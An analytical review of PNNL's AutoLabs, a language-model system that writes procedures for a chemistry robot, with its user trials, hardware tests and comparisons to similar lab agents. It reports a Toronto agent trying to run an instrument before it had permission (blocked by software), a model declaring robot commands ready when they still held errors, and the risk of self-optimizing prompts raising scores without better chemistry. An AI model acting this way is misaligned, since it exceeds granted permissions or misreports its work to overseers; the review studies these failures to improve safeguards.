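The omission could have ruined the comparison between the eight compounds. Each vial needs 0.75 millimoles of one of them. For 1-iodobutane, which is much denser than water, that is 138 mg, or 85 microliters. If AutoLabs treated each milligram as a microliter, the robot would add 62 percent too much. For 1-chlorobutane, which is less dense than water, it would add 11 percent too little. Job thought that a non-expert might overlook the note. The calculation tools account for density automatically, so the agent had probably not called them. This fits the automated tests, in which o3-mini seldom used those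 tools.

**Experiment 4 (ester synthesis).** AutoLabs asked useful questions about the physical state of the starting materials and about how Job wanted the calculations done, and she praised their accuracy. It did not add the solid first, which must be benzoic acid, the only solid in the experiment, but it corrected the order after one request. AutoLabs may have been following its prompt, which allows a water-based liquid to be added before a solid, because this experiment uses water as the solvent. The correction would not affect F1, which does not depend on order.

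**Experiment 5 (timed ester synthesis).** Job thought the plan for the vial timers was excellent, but AutoLabs then inserted a delay that made them useless. With a 150-minute delay between moving the vials onto the hot plate and taking them off, for instance, all 24 would react for at least 150 minutes, and the experiment would not show how fast the reaction goes. AutoLabs removed the delay when Job asked. It still often left out mixing, and it did not cool the plate at the end, though the request never mentioned cooling.

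Job concluded that AutoLabs' reliability depends heavily on how detailed a request the user can write. That dependence fits poorly with the system's purpose, because a user who knows to ask for a cooling step and a stirring speed already knows much of what the robot needs.

### Errors that the expert missed

Job's final procedures still contained mistakes. In Experiment 3, she didn't notice that AutoLabs had left out stirring commands. In Experiment 4, AutoLabs assigned caps and stirring rates to the wrong plate. In Experiment 5, it misplaced a command that sets the stirring rate to zero and added an unnecessary delay.

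Panapitiya and colleagues list a superfluous delay among the errors Job missed, but it is unclear whether this was the delay that disabled the timers. They write that AutoLabs removed that delay at her request, while Rock-Torcivia reports that she missed it. There may have been two delays, or Job may have overlooked the problem at first and noticed it later.

The next table estimates how little such mistakes affect the scores. The figures come from applying the published formulas to reference procedures altered to include one plausible version of each error, not from the trial. The nRMSE would be zero in all three cases because the chemicals are right.

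| Error | Possible effect | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exp. 3: no command to start or stop stirring | Liquids that don't mix with water may react poorly | 0.94 |
| Exp. 4: the reaction plate's cap step and both stirring commands go to the other plate | Alcohol evaporates from open vials at 80 °C | 0.86 |
| Exp. 5: stirring rate of zero instead of a working speed, plus an extra delay | No mixing, and possibly the wrong reaction times | 0.97 |

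The team suggests that people miss these details because they concentrate on the chemicals and because the right setting is sometimes a matter of opinion. An omission, such as a missing stirring command, is also harder to spot than a wrong amount because there is nothing on the page to question.

This is a poor result for human review as a safeguard. Job was close to an ideal reviewer because she knew the robot, had designed the experiments and had instructions to look for mistakes. A chemist new to Big Kahuna would probably miss more of these errors, especially when checking a 21-step list at the end of a long day.

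The trial is evidence against the team's own proposal that experts should guide the overall strategy while AutoLabs takes care of the details. The team reasons that an automated system with self-checks "excels at these detail-oriented verifications", and Job describes the same division of labor in PNNL's news release. But if the users had the version with guided checks, every mistake that Job missed had already passed those checks. The automated tests also count against the proposal, because settings such as cooling were among the things AutoLabs most often left out.

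Elsewhere in the paper, Panapitiya and colleagues recommend combining expert oversight with "rigorous, automated validation for procedural details", which is a better idea if the validation is ordinary code. A program could block any heating step that has no cap step before it, or warn the user about any delay between starting the vial timers and waiting for them. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes software for automated laboratories that runs similar checks before an experiment, simulating the liquid handling to track volumes and testing the robot's planned movements for collisions. Those checks would not catch a missing stirring command, so PNNL would have to write rules for the mistakes that AutoLabs tends to make.

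### What the users' role in the project means

The users in the trials had worked on the project, but the paper's account of the trials gives only their professions. The three non-experts may have known little chemistry, but they knew AutoLabs better than almost anyone. For example, the system prompt tells the agents to ask the user, when in doubt, whether a transfer is "uniform" or "discrete". The people who built AutoLabs know what those terms mean, but a visiting chemist probably would not. They also knew its common mistakes, although the rules of the trial did not let them use that knowledge to correct anything.

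Job's scores probably overstate how well other experts would do, because the reference procedures reflect her own way of running the experiments. Her corrections moved AutoLabs's answer toward the reference used for scoring. Another engineer might have made equally good changes and received a lower score. But because Job knew the experiments so well, the errors she missed are stronger evidence that AutoLabs's mistakes can be hard to catch.

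PNNL's stated aim was to make Big Kahuna accessible to more scientists, and the paper claims that AutoLabs substantially lowers the barrier to automated experiments. Neither trial included the people who would benefit most, chemists who understand their reactions but have no training on the robot. Such a chemist might answer AutoLabs' questions much better than the data scientists did, and might notice an unstirred reaction, but still not know which plate needs the caps. The trials therefore don't test the claim about access, though the non-experts' scores give some reason to doubt it.

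In the June news release, PNNL also says that AutoLabs performs nearly as well as a scientist who is well trained on the robot. The team never had such a scientist write procedures under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with AutoLabs's. In the expert trial, a trained user had to correct AutoLabs in Experiments 3, 4 and 5.

### What an independent study would need

A convincing study would recruit chemists from outside the project who had never programmed Big Kahuna. They should bring their own experiments, because deciding what to write is part of the difficulty.

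A user test of AutoLabs would also need to compare it with the way people work now. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) offers a simple template from another field, in which 15 people with varied technical backgrounds tried both a language-model interface and conventional programming on tasks such as classifying images. AutoLabs would be compared with Unchained Labs' own software, used with the usual help from an engineer.

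Time and workload are worth measuring as well as accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite a user study which found that ORGANA, a robotic chemistry assistant that also takes instructions in plain language, saved users 80.3 percent of their time on average and cut frustration and physical demand by more than half. PNNL did not report time or workload for its trials. It also did not report how often users needed help, which would be important for a laboratory with one engineer and many chemists.

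The number of users tested also matters. If all three users in a test got a usable procedure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If all 15 users in a test succeeded, the upper limit would be 18 percent, and with 30 out of 30 it would be about 10 percent.

Engineers who had no part in building AutoLabs should judge the results without knowing which procedures came from it. To test human review directly, the researchers could plant known errors in some of the procedures, including a missing stirring command and a cap step on the wrong plate, and count how many the chemists find. None of this would require the robot, because the participants would only write and check lists of steps.

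## Runs on the robot, time saved and use at PNNL

The automated tests and user trials both ended with a list of steps. Big Kahuna needs a working file, so the team also tested whether the robot could load and run AutoLabs' output. Panapitiya and colleagues describe these hardware tests in two short paragraphs of the journal paper, but not in the main text of the preprint.

### Loading, simulating and running the files

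| Test | Result | What a pass makes unlikely | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the file into the robot's software | Every file loaded for Experiments 1 to 4, with occasional failures for Experiment 5 | A badly formed file | Wrong amounts and missing steps |
| Simulation without moving the arms | All five experiments passed | Steps that the robot cannot perform | Steps that are possible but wrong for the experiment |
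| Physical run | Experiments 1 and 2 ran successfully | Mechanical trouble with dispensing, capping or mixing | Wrong concentrations, unless somebody measures the samples |

During development, the team regularly loaded samples of AutoLabs' procedures into the robot's software. The final version had a 100 percent success rate in Experiments 1 to 4, but the paper does not give the number of files loaded. If the team loaded ten files for an experiment and all ten worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 200 files, the upper limit would be 1.5 percent.

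The team attributes the failures in Experiment 5 to "multi-plate complexities". But Experiment 4 also has two plates and its files always loaded, so having two plates can't be the whole explanation. Unlike Experiment 4, Experiment 5 moves whole vials between plates and times each one, and the system prompt in the preprint gives contradictory instructions for writing those steps.

These failures also seem to conflict with the team's statement that fixed rules can generate hardware files "with perfect accuracy". Perhaps the rules don't cover every timed transfer, or the language model sometimes writes one in a form the rules can't translate. Either way, a file that won't load is fairly harmless, because the user finds out before the robot has touched any chemicals.

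In simulation mode, the robot's software works through the procedure while the arms stay still. The five procedures from Heather Job's AutoLabs sessions all loaded, and the team reports that all five then ran in simulation. Panapitiya and colleagues write that simulation "does confirm the validity of the procedure".

The team's own user trial suggests otherwise, because Job's final procedures still contained errors such as missing stirring commands. If the team simulated those same procedures, which seems likely, all of those errors passed the simulation. The simulation shows that Big Kahuna can perform the steps in a procedure, but it doesn't show whether a necessary step such as stirring is missing.

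### The two physical runs

The robot ran only the calibration samples and the battery electrolytes, the two experiments that PNNL rates as easiest. Their reference procedures involve dispensing powders and liquids, capping, vortexing, heating and stirring, so the runs probably used much of the machine. Neither experiment involves a chemical reaction, a second plate, a transfer or a vial timer.

They were also the experiments in which AutoLabs needed the least help from Job. The procedures with mistakes she missed apparently never reached the robot. A physical run of Experiment 3 could have shown whether the missing stirring commands affected the yield.

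Panapitiya and colleagues call both runs successful and describe them as a complete workflow from idea to execution. They don't say how many times the robot ran each experiment or report any measurements of the finished samples, so "successful" seems to mean that the robot completed the steps.

The obvious way to check the eight calibration samples would be to run them through an analytical instrument and see whether the readings rise in proportion to the intended amount of naphthalene. But if every vial had half that amount, the readings would still fall on a straight line. Catching that error would require comparing the samples with one prepared separately, or having the robot weigh each vial after adding the powder.

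PNNL has done this kind of check on Big Kahuna before. In the solubility study, which Job co-wrote, Noh and colleagues first prepared two reference solutions of the battery compound, intended to be 1.0 M and 2.0 M, and measured them at 0.98 M and 1.98 M. They also put two control samples in every batch, whose results varied by less than 5 percent from batch to batch. Similar checks on AutoLabs' samples would have taken a little more work and tested the chemistry as well as the file.

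Only a measurement could also show whether moisture had degraded the electrolytes. One of the salts in Experiment 2, lithium hexafluorophosphate, breaks down in contact with moisture. Noh and colleagues dispensed their powders and solvents inside a glove box filled with argon, but the steps AutoLabs can write don't specify the surrounding atmosphere. PNNL's operators know this chemistry well and may have run the experiment under argon anyway. A less experienced laboratory could follow every step correctly and still produce degraded electrolytes.

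### What PNNL told the public

According to PNNL's June news release, Panapitiya said AutoLabs successfully translated the experiments into steps for Big Kahuna "in every instance". All five of Job's procedures loaded, so this is true if each experiment counts as one instance and an expert may correct the result. The claim doesn't hold for every file AutoLabs produced, because some for Experiment 5 failed to load.

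PNNL treats this success as a sign that AutoLabs performs nearly as well as a scientist trained on the robot. But such a scientist would be expected, at a minimum, to write steps that the robot will accept. Writing steps that carry out the intended experiment is harder, and Job had to intervene in that part.

In the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues called AutoLabs' performance "near-expert", which compares it with a person. The journal version is more careful and compares it only with the expert's written answers, which is what the team measured. The news release, published the same day as the journal version, again compared AutoLabs with a person.

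Job says in the release that AutoLabs lets human experts "learn to use Big Kahuna quickly". That may well be her experience with colleagues, but neither user trial measured learning. The release doesn't include the number of experiments the robot physically ran, but Rock-Torcivia reported that it was two of the five, under a headline with the words "still needs an expert in the loop".

### Whether AutoLabs saves time

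The case for AutoLabs is largely that it saves time. PNNL staff estimate that setting up a run can take weeks, and PNNL says AutoLabs can translate experimental goals quickly. That is plausible, since language models usually write a page of text in minutes or less. But the team published no comparison of setup times for the same experiment with and without AutoLabs. It reported how many tokens each version used and how often the agents handed over work, but not how long a session lasted.

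The tests also began after some of the slow work was done. "Weeks" presumably means calendar time, including waits for meetings and replies, and part of the discussion must be about what the experiment should be. Job's five requests already specified most of that, including the ratios of acid to alcohol and the loading of each salt. A chemist with a vaguer idea would still have to make those decisions, with AutoLabs or with an engineer. Someone would also have to review the steps, prepare the stock solutions and load the robot.

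PNNL says its Big Kahuna robot can run 5 to 10 times more experiments than people working by hand, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. The robot had this advantage before AutoLabs existed.

The solubility study has the best published timings for the robot, but they depend heavily on what the robot is compared with. Noh and colleagues give 525 minutes per sample for manual work and 39 for the robot. This comparison assumes that a person finishes one sample before starting the next. If the 525 minutes include the eight hours (480 minutes) that each sample has to stand, everything else takes only 45 minutes.

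A sensible person would let all the samples stand together. For 42 samples, this would take

$$42 \times 45 + 480 = 2{,}370\ \text{minutes},$$

or about 40 hours, compared with 27 hours for the robot. On that comparison, Big Kahuna is only about 1.5 times as fast. It still has a large advantage, because the person would spend more than 31 of those hours working at the bench, while the robot's only manual step was carrying the tubes to and from the instrument that analyzed them.

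None of these times appears to include designing the run, which is the part that AutoLabs could shorten. How much this matters depends on how often a laboratory reuses a design. Suppose the design takes *S* hours and each plate takes 27 hours, as in the solubility study. The total for *n* plates is then

$$T = S + 27n$$

Suppose also that an engineer and a chemist need 80 hours for the design, and AutoLabs cuts this to 8. Both numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has published real ones.

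| Plates run with the same design | Total with an 80-hour design | Total with an 8-hour design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 hours | 35 hours | 3.1 times |
| 6 | 242 hours | 170 hours | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 620 hours | 548 hours | 1.1 times |

Noh and colleagues tested up to 40 new formulations per plate, so their 218 measurements would fill about six plates. The solvents changed from plate to plate, but the procedure stayed much the same, so AutoLabs would help at the start of a screening project like that and then help less as it went on. It would be most useful to a laboratory that runs many different experiments once or twice each, and to chemists who otherwise wouldn't use the robot because they can't get an engineer's time.

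On the same assumptions, repeating one in ten single-plate runs because of a bad procedure would add less than 3 hours on average, far less than the 72 hours saved. Mistakes that nobody notices are more serious, because they produce wrong data instead of a delay.

PNNL could settle much of this by logging, for each new experiment, the dates of the first request and the approved file, and the hours the chemist and the engineer each spent on it. Engineer hours are probably the most important figure, since a system that takes a chemist all afternoon but only ten minutes of Job's time would still relieve the bottleneck.

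### Who uses it

The code has been public since the preprint appeared in September 2025, and PNNL invites other researchers to download it from GitHub. Panapitiya and colleagues also put the reference procedures and chemical amounts there, so another group could repeat the automated tests without a robot.

There seems to be no published account of anyone outside the team using AutoLabs. Kumar and colleagues list it in a table of laboratory systems in their review and credit it with making self-correction a subject of study in its own right. They describe the published tests but didn't run the software themselves.

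How much PNNL uses AutoLabs is almost as unclear. The laboratory studies battery materials on Big Kahuna, but neither the paper nor the June release names a battery project that AutoLabs helped set up or a chemist outside the team who has tried it. The two physical runs in the paper were test experiments. PNNL may use AutoLabs regularly without having mentioned it, though the June release, which was about making the robot accessible to more scientists, would have been a natural place to do so.

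To use AutoLabs, another laboratory would need a Big Kahuna, and its deck might differ from PNNL's because buyers choose much of the equipment. The team worked out the structure of the hardware file from PNNL's past experiments. A laboratory with different dispensers or plates would probably have to revise the system prompt and the translation rules, then test the files again on its own machine.

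### Planned features

Besides literature review, hypothesis generation and memory, Panapitiya and colleagues propose letting AutoLabs retrieve material from the web and from collections of papers that the user selects. They also suggest automatic prompt optimization, in which the system would revise its own instructions to get better answers, and an "agent evolution mechanism" that would try different teams of agents on new tasks and keep the best. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the team is developing feedback mechanisms for adding safeguards over time.

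Memory could help AutoLabs avoid errors like those in the published tests. If Job corrects a missing cooling step once, AutoLabs could remember to include it next time. But memory could also preserve a mistake that nobody corrected. The retrieval tests are another reason for caution, since giving AutoLabs three past procedures made its better version slightly worse. PNNL would need a way to decide which past runs are good enough to learn from, and a finished run would qualify only if somebody had also measured the samples.

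Automatic prompt optimization has a related problem because it relies on a score to judge each prompt. A missing catalyst barely changes the existing scores, and the vial timers don't affect them at all. A system that rewrote its own prompt to raise these scores could match the reference procedures more closely without getting better at chemistry. PNNL would do well to fix the scoring first and use more than five experiments.

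If AutoLabs took on literature review and hypothesis generation, the current tests couldn't assess that work, because there is no reference answer for a good hypothesis. PNNL also has SciLink, a multi-agent system that helps with hypothesis generation, experiment design, simulation and analysis. In PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), the physical scientist Maxim Ziatdinov says it can propose and plan experiments, analyze the data, and revise a hypothesis or suggest a new one. Passing a plan from SciLink to AutoLabs might be easier than building the same abilities into AutoLabs, although PNNL has not announced any such connection.

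### The Center for Robotics and Autonomy and ARCADIA

SciLink is part of a larger program. PNNL has set up a Center for Robotics and Autonomy, whose director, Bob Runkle, says autonomy "will touch every experiment in five years". PNNL is committing more than $5 million a year to the effort. Its main project is ARCADIA, which stands for Agentic Robotics and Curated AI Data for Intelligent Autonomy. PNNL wants this software to link AI agents, robots and data across the laboratory.

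ARCADIA's "experiment execution agents" have nearly the same purpose as AutoLabs. PNNL says they translate experimental designs into precise instructions for liquid handlers, spectrometers and plate readers. Other agents in the platform are supposed to propose hypotheses, adjust conditions during a run and analyze the results. PNNL describes much of this in the future tense and calls the platform an emerging capability, so it's hard to tell how much already works.

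None of PNNL's published descriptions of the center or ARCADIA mentions AutoLabs. ARCADIA's page lists two liquid handlers, from Opentrons and Tecan, but not Big Kahuna. AutoLabs has its own page under PNNL's generative AI program, which paid for it, while a separate autonomy investment funds ARCADIA. The center lists an autonomous laboratory with two robotic platforms for electrolyte research, for which PNNL also uses Big Kahuna, but PNNL doesn't name the robots. PNNL says that researchers can do in a day what used to take weeks or months, but again it hasn't published a comparison.

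The two projects could still be combined. Malachi Schram, who leads the development of ARCADIA, told PNNL that much work on AI agents is under way across the laboratory and that the center wants to learn from all of it. The aim is to build a common platform that includes earlier and current projects. Panapitiya and colleagues name Opentrons and Tecan machines as examples of robots that AutoLabs could be adapted to. Both brands are widely used, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

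If ARCADIA takes over this work, the AutoLabs tests may be more useful to it than the AutoLabs code. PNNL's *Center for Robotics and Autonomy* page says the center's mission includes making autonomous experiments "systematically validated and demonstrably reliable", but PNNL's descriptions of ARCADIA don't give error rates for its agents. The five AutoLabs requests and their reference procedures could be a starting point for measuring those error rates, with new experiments added for other robots.

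The center also plans checkpoints where scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work continues. AutoLabs already has such a checkpoint, and Job missed errors there in three of five experiments. ARCADIA's designers could use that result to decide what a reviewer should see. For example, a program could flag a reaction that has no stirring so that the reviewer can confirm whether this is intentional. The center's Autonomy Studio, where staff build virtual copies of laboratories to test experiments before running them, would be a good place to try this if the copies check the chemistry as well as the robot's movements.

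## Evidence from similar systems and other automated laboratories

Several other groups have connected language models to laboratory equipment, and their results help show which parts of PNNL's design are sound. The systems differ most in what happens between the model producing text and the hardware moving.

### What the earlier systems let the model write

Robots could already run long series of chemistry experiments without a language model. Kumar and colleagues cite a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments on light-activated catalysts in eight days in 2020, with a statistical search program choosing the mixtures. Language models added a way to instruct such machines in ordinary English.

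Coscientist (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to the web, documentation and automated equipment that it could control by writing code. The system planned and ran several chemistry tasks, including a search for better conditions for palladium-catalyzed cross-coupling, a common way to join two carbon-based molecules. Writing code gave the model a lot of freedom, but errors in the code could cause the equipment to run an experiment incorrectly.

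CLAIRify, from the same year, restricts the model to a specialized programming language. A separate program checks each draft for syntax errors and broken rules, and the model revises the draft until it passes. Conventional software then plans the robot's movements. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, point out that these checks don't fully cover collisions and other physical problems.

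AutoLabs uses fixed rules to turn a list of steps into the final robot file, but a model writes that list, and AutoLabs has no program like CLAIRify's to check it.

ORGANA (2025) builds on CLAIRify and uses the language model mainly to converse with the user, which includes interpreting requests, clarifying ambiguities and reporting results. Other software handles scheduling, vision and movement. ORGANA carried out a 19-step electrochemistry plan this way. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models are good at interpreting a scientist's intent and coordinating instruments, but less suited to directly controlling quantities that affect safety. AutoLabs mostly follows this division, although its model still chooses the temperatures and stirring speeds the robot uses.

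### Checking instructions against fixed rules

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes the recent system most similar to AutoLabs, an agent from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The agent works inside the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules and runs experiments across many instruments. The user describes an experiment, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes a protocol in YAML, a structured text format.

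EOS then uses ordinary code to check that every device in the protocol exists, that no two steps are waiting for each other, and that values have the right units and fall within the permitted ranges. It returns all the errors to the agent at once, and the agent corrects them. The user can edit the protocol as a diagram and must approve any action that changes something in the laboratory. AutoLabs also includes user review, but it doesn't have code that performs these checks.

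The team ran the agent 65 times on four requests for mixing colored liquids. In 63 runs, the user did not need to correct the protocol. All 65 runs used a simulated color-mixing laboratory, although the abstract presents the 97 percent success rate as covering three simulated laboratories.

The validation code probably contributed little to that score. Over 35 runs of the main request, it prompted an average of only 0.1 corrections per run, so the model usually wrote a valid protocol without help. It also missed both failures. One protocol mixed the colors before fetching a beaker, and the other had an error in a Python file, which the code doesn't check.

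A harder request was for a three-phase study of how to purify a drug compound by crystallization. The agent's protocol was close to the original laboratory's, but it optimized only the yield, while the original also optimized purity and the removal of impurities. The request hadn't specified any of these goals. When the team gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the goals were missing and asked about them.

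Angelopoulos and colleagues identify unstated assumptions as the main source of errors, which agrees with what PNNL found about cooling steps and waiting times. They also offer some support for AutoLabs' practice of asking the user questions. This seems to conflict with PNNL's trial, in which non-experts who answered questions got worse procedures than the automated tests did on the easier experiments. But users can usually answer a question about the goal of an experiment, while a software engineer may not know whether a chemical is a liquid. The EOS agent also suggests several possible answers to each question, which should help.

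The team calculated that specifying the crystallization study takes at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes by hand and about 140 with the agent. PNNL could measure effort the same way, though this count leaves out the time a user spends thinking and checking. The EOS team hasn't yet run a formal study with laboratory scientists either.

At the University of Glasgow, Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, start from published procedures instead of a conversation. Their system, ACRA, translates a procedure into XDL, a programming language for chemistry that works on different robots. The translation then goes through three checks:

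- A parser looks for invalid code, badly defined units, and missing equipment or chemicals.
- A second language model compares the code with the original text and looks for missing or misplaced steps.
- A simulation of the chosen robot rejects impossible settings, such as a temperature outside its range.

ACRA returns any errors to the model for another attempt, up to six rounds. Of 150 procedures, 149 became valid code and 142 passed all three checks. A check of the code alone would have accepted seven procedures that failed later. The team also ran six syntheses on two robotic platforms.

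Passing these checks is weaker evidence than a chemist's approval, because a language model does one of them. Pagel and colleagues acknowledge that the parser and simulation can't guarantee a complete or accurate procedure, and they rely on the second model to find missing steps. AutoLabs also has a model review its steps, but ACRA's reviewer can compare the code with a full written procedure. The AutoLabs reviewer has only the chemist's request and the conversation, which may not mention stirring or cooling.

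ACRA also checks for incomplete procedures before translating them. It marked 201 of 717 procedures from ten papers as incomplete. The team checked a sample of 39 procedures by hand and found that ACRA had classified only about two-thirds of them correctly. Recognizing that information is missing is therefore hard in itself, and AutoLabs has to do it before it can ask a useful question.

### Simulating the robots

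PRISM, built at Argonne National Laboratory, adds a detailed physical simulation. Several robots work together in its laboratory, including a liquid handler, an arm that carries plates, and machines that seal, heat and read them. A model writes the commands for these robots in YAML. Argonne's control software checks that each robot exists and can perform the action, then runs the commands on virtual copies of the machines. The simulation reports collisions, missing plates and positions an arm can't reach, and the model uses them to revise its commands.

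Hsu and colleagues argue that simple translation rules are often not enough in such a laboratory. For example, an instruction to seal a plate can require an arm to collect the plate, carry it to the sealer and put it down before sealing starts. Their argument is consistent with PNNL's choice of fixed rules, because AutoLabs writes for a single workstation whose own software handles the movements. But it suggests that the same approach would be harder to extend to a laboratory with many machines.

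The team tested six models on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. The correct workflow has 18 robot commands, and GPT-5 got all of them right on the first attempt. The other five did not open the heating device or the plate reader before inserting a plate, so the arm would have pushed the plate against a closed device.

The best of those five, Claude Opus 4.1, still had an F1 score of 0.94 because it omitted only two of the 18 commands, but either omission would have ruined the run and could have damaged equipment. AutoLabs' F1 scores can likewise be high even when a procedure contains an error that would ruin the run.

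With feedback from the simulation, the remaining models produced physically possible workflows in two or three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both omissions after the simulation reported one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported one and needed another attempt.

Hsu and colleagues also tested what happens without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that left two plates in a plate reader with room for one, then asked it to review its own commands. The model found the conflict and moved a plate. This blocked another position, which the model corrected in the next review. It then reported that the commands were ready, although they still put plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way.

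This result comes from one model working on one plan, but it gives reason to doubt AutoLabs' unguided check, which also ends when a model judges the plan acceptable. PNNL found that such reviews reduced errors in chemical amounts. Both findings can be right, because a model can often detect a miscalculated volume by rereading the text, but a closed lid is easier to detect when a simulated arm hits it.

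The simulation could also miss errors. It passed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's workflow, which never removed the seal from the plate before the plate reader measured it. Leaving the seal on causes no collision, so only a researcher noticed the mistake. The missing stirring commands in Heather Job's AutoLabs procedures are the same kind of error.

Unlike PNNL, the Argonne team reported a measurement from its physical run. The samples with DNA to copy gave a strong signal, the controls without it stayed at the baseline, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got doing the same experiment by hand.

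### Measuring during the run

AutoLabs sets every amount and waiting time before the robot starts, and it cannot write steps that respond to measurements. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, a paper on programmable chemistry robots, argues that platforms need to correct errors as they happen and calls those without sensors "dangerous and not universal". Two recent systems show what measurements can add.

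In *AgentChemist*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot with an arm, also called AgentChemist, at East China Normal University. The main test was titration, which involves adding a base to an acid little by little while measuring the acidity. The robot squeezes a pipette at a steady rate, pauses when the pH changes, and continues once the reading is stable.

Language models monitor the run through cameras and a microphone. The microphone helps because clear liquid in glass is hard to see, while a falling drop makes a recognizable noise. The robot also estimates the volume from how far its gripper has closed. The software combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and ignores readings taken when the robot isn't supposed to be dispensing. If it can't handle a problem, it reports the problem to the user and waits for instructions.

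Three titrations of maleic acid gave values for the acid's strength within 2.6 percent of the published values. In another test, the robot measured a calcium solution as 3.2 percent weaker than it was. These results provide more evidence about the chemistry than AutoLabs' two physical runs do, because Wei and colleagues compared their measurements with known values.

One titration lasted nearly eight hours without an error. This is good evidence of reliability, but because nothing went wrong, the run didn't test how well the robot would respond to a blocked pipette or a spill. Titration is also unusually favorable because the sensor directly measures the quantity that determines when to stop. Big Kahuna would have no similar probe for checking whether each of 48 capped vials is reacting properly.

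The k-agents system works on a quantum processor, a very different kind of equipment. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to tune the microwave signals that control the processor, which has to be done repeatedly because the best settings drift over time. The agents translate each instruction into Python code that calls experiments the laboratory has already programmed. A language model then examines a plot of the results and reports whether the experiment worked. In one case, the measurement was too short to determine a frequency, so the agents ran a longer one.

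With GPT-4o, k-agents correctly translated 97 percent of 80 test instructions. GPT-4o did much worse in AutoLabs, where it often treated a diluted additive as pure. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In k-agents, the model mainly chooses a prepared experiment and fills in its settings, while in AutoLabs it has to build a long procedure and calculate the contents of every vial. This supports giving AutoLabs prepared modules for common sequences, such as "heat, stir, wait and cool," so that the model can't omit a step.

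Cao and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on their processor do little harm, because the agents can usually try again. A failed run on Big Kahuna, however, can waste a plate of chemicals and a night of robot time. The only way to interrupt k-agents is to stop the whole program, which would be a more serious limitation in a chemistry laboratory.

### Limiting what an agent can start

Most of the safeguards in a University of Toronto system control whether its agent may act. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had the agent measure 28 samples from a study of how to make an organic dye. People designed and prepared the samples with the agent's help. The agent chose the order in which to measure them and interpreted the results from an LC-MS instrument, which separates the compounds in a sample and measures the masses of their molecules.

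The agent can't send commands directly to the instrument. A researcher first approves the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement of a sample), then separately gives the agent permission to run. Software checks every request against these limits and against the state of the instrument.

During the study, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or postponed 12 requests:

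| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already waiting in the queue | 3 |
| The agent tried to set up the same study again | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet given permission to run | 1 |

Most of these requests would have wasted time rather than caused harm. The last one matters more because the agent tried to use the instrument before it had permission, and the software stopped it. A prompt that tells an agent to wait can't guarantee that it will wait.

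The limits were less firm for people. When the researcher decided to measure every sample, the approved maximum of 20 injections was too low, and the interface had no way to change it. The new maximum of 30 went into the study's record without going through the approval process. Liu and colleagues report this, and also that they didn't test the emergency stop.

AutoLabs does well on this point, perhaps by accident. Its agents produce a file that has to go into Big Kahuna's own software, so they cannot directly start the robot. If PNNL connects the two programs to save time, it will lose that separation and should replace it with something like the Toronto checks.

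### How the protections compare

| System | What the model writes | What checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs | A list of steps | A language model and the user, with fixed rules for the conversion and an optional simulation | Missing stirring or cooling |
| EOS agent | A protocol in YAML | Validation code and the user | A wrong assumption about the experiment |
| ACRA | A program in XDL | A parser, a second model and a simulation | An error that both models overlook |
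| PRISM | Commands for several robots | Validation code, a physical simulation and a researcher | A missing step that causes no collision |
| AgentChemist | A plan that the robot follows | Sensors, cameras and sound during the run | A fault that leaves no clear signal |
| k-agents | Python code | A model that examines each result | Damage before the result arrives |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | Requests to measure samples | Limits that a researcher approves and software enforces | A sample that never reaches the detector |

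These protections cover different errors, so a laboratory could combine several. Validation code would be the easiest to add to AutoLabs, but the EOS results suggest it would do little about misunderstandings, which need better questions or a reviewer who knows the experiment.

The evidence on using several agents is mixed. Hsu and colleagues conclude that dividing the planning among several agents works better than using one, but their PCR scores don't clearly support this. The averages below cover the five models in their planning test and come from the published scores.

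| Request | Average F1, several agents | Average F1, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes and positions given | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Only the general goal given | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The comparison is even biased toward the multi-agent design, because the team used GPT-5's multi-agent answer as the reference. The multi-agent design did better on a longer cell-staining procedure, where single models often left out chemicals or put steps in the wrong order, but the team reported no scores for it. PNNL's best average F1 also came from a single agent. Neither study shows that a laboratory needs several agents for a short, well-specified experiment.

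The systems' scores can't be compared directly because they measure different things. EOS's 97 percent is the share of whole protocols that need no correction, ACRA's 95 percent is the share of procedures that pass its own checks, and k-agents' 97 percent is for single instructions. AutoLabs' score is an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9. If a model translated each instruction correctly 97 percent of the time, independently, it would get a 20-step procedure entirely right only 54 percent of the time. PRISM's workflow with an F1 of 0.94 would count as a complete failure if scored as a whole protocol.

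The models also differ. PNNL used GPT-4o and o3-mini, while the Argonne tests included GPT-5 and the Toronto team used Claude Opus 5. A better score could come from a newer model, an easier task or a better design. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating results from different data, prompts and model versions as a single ranking.

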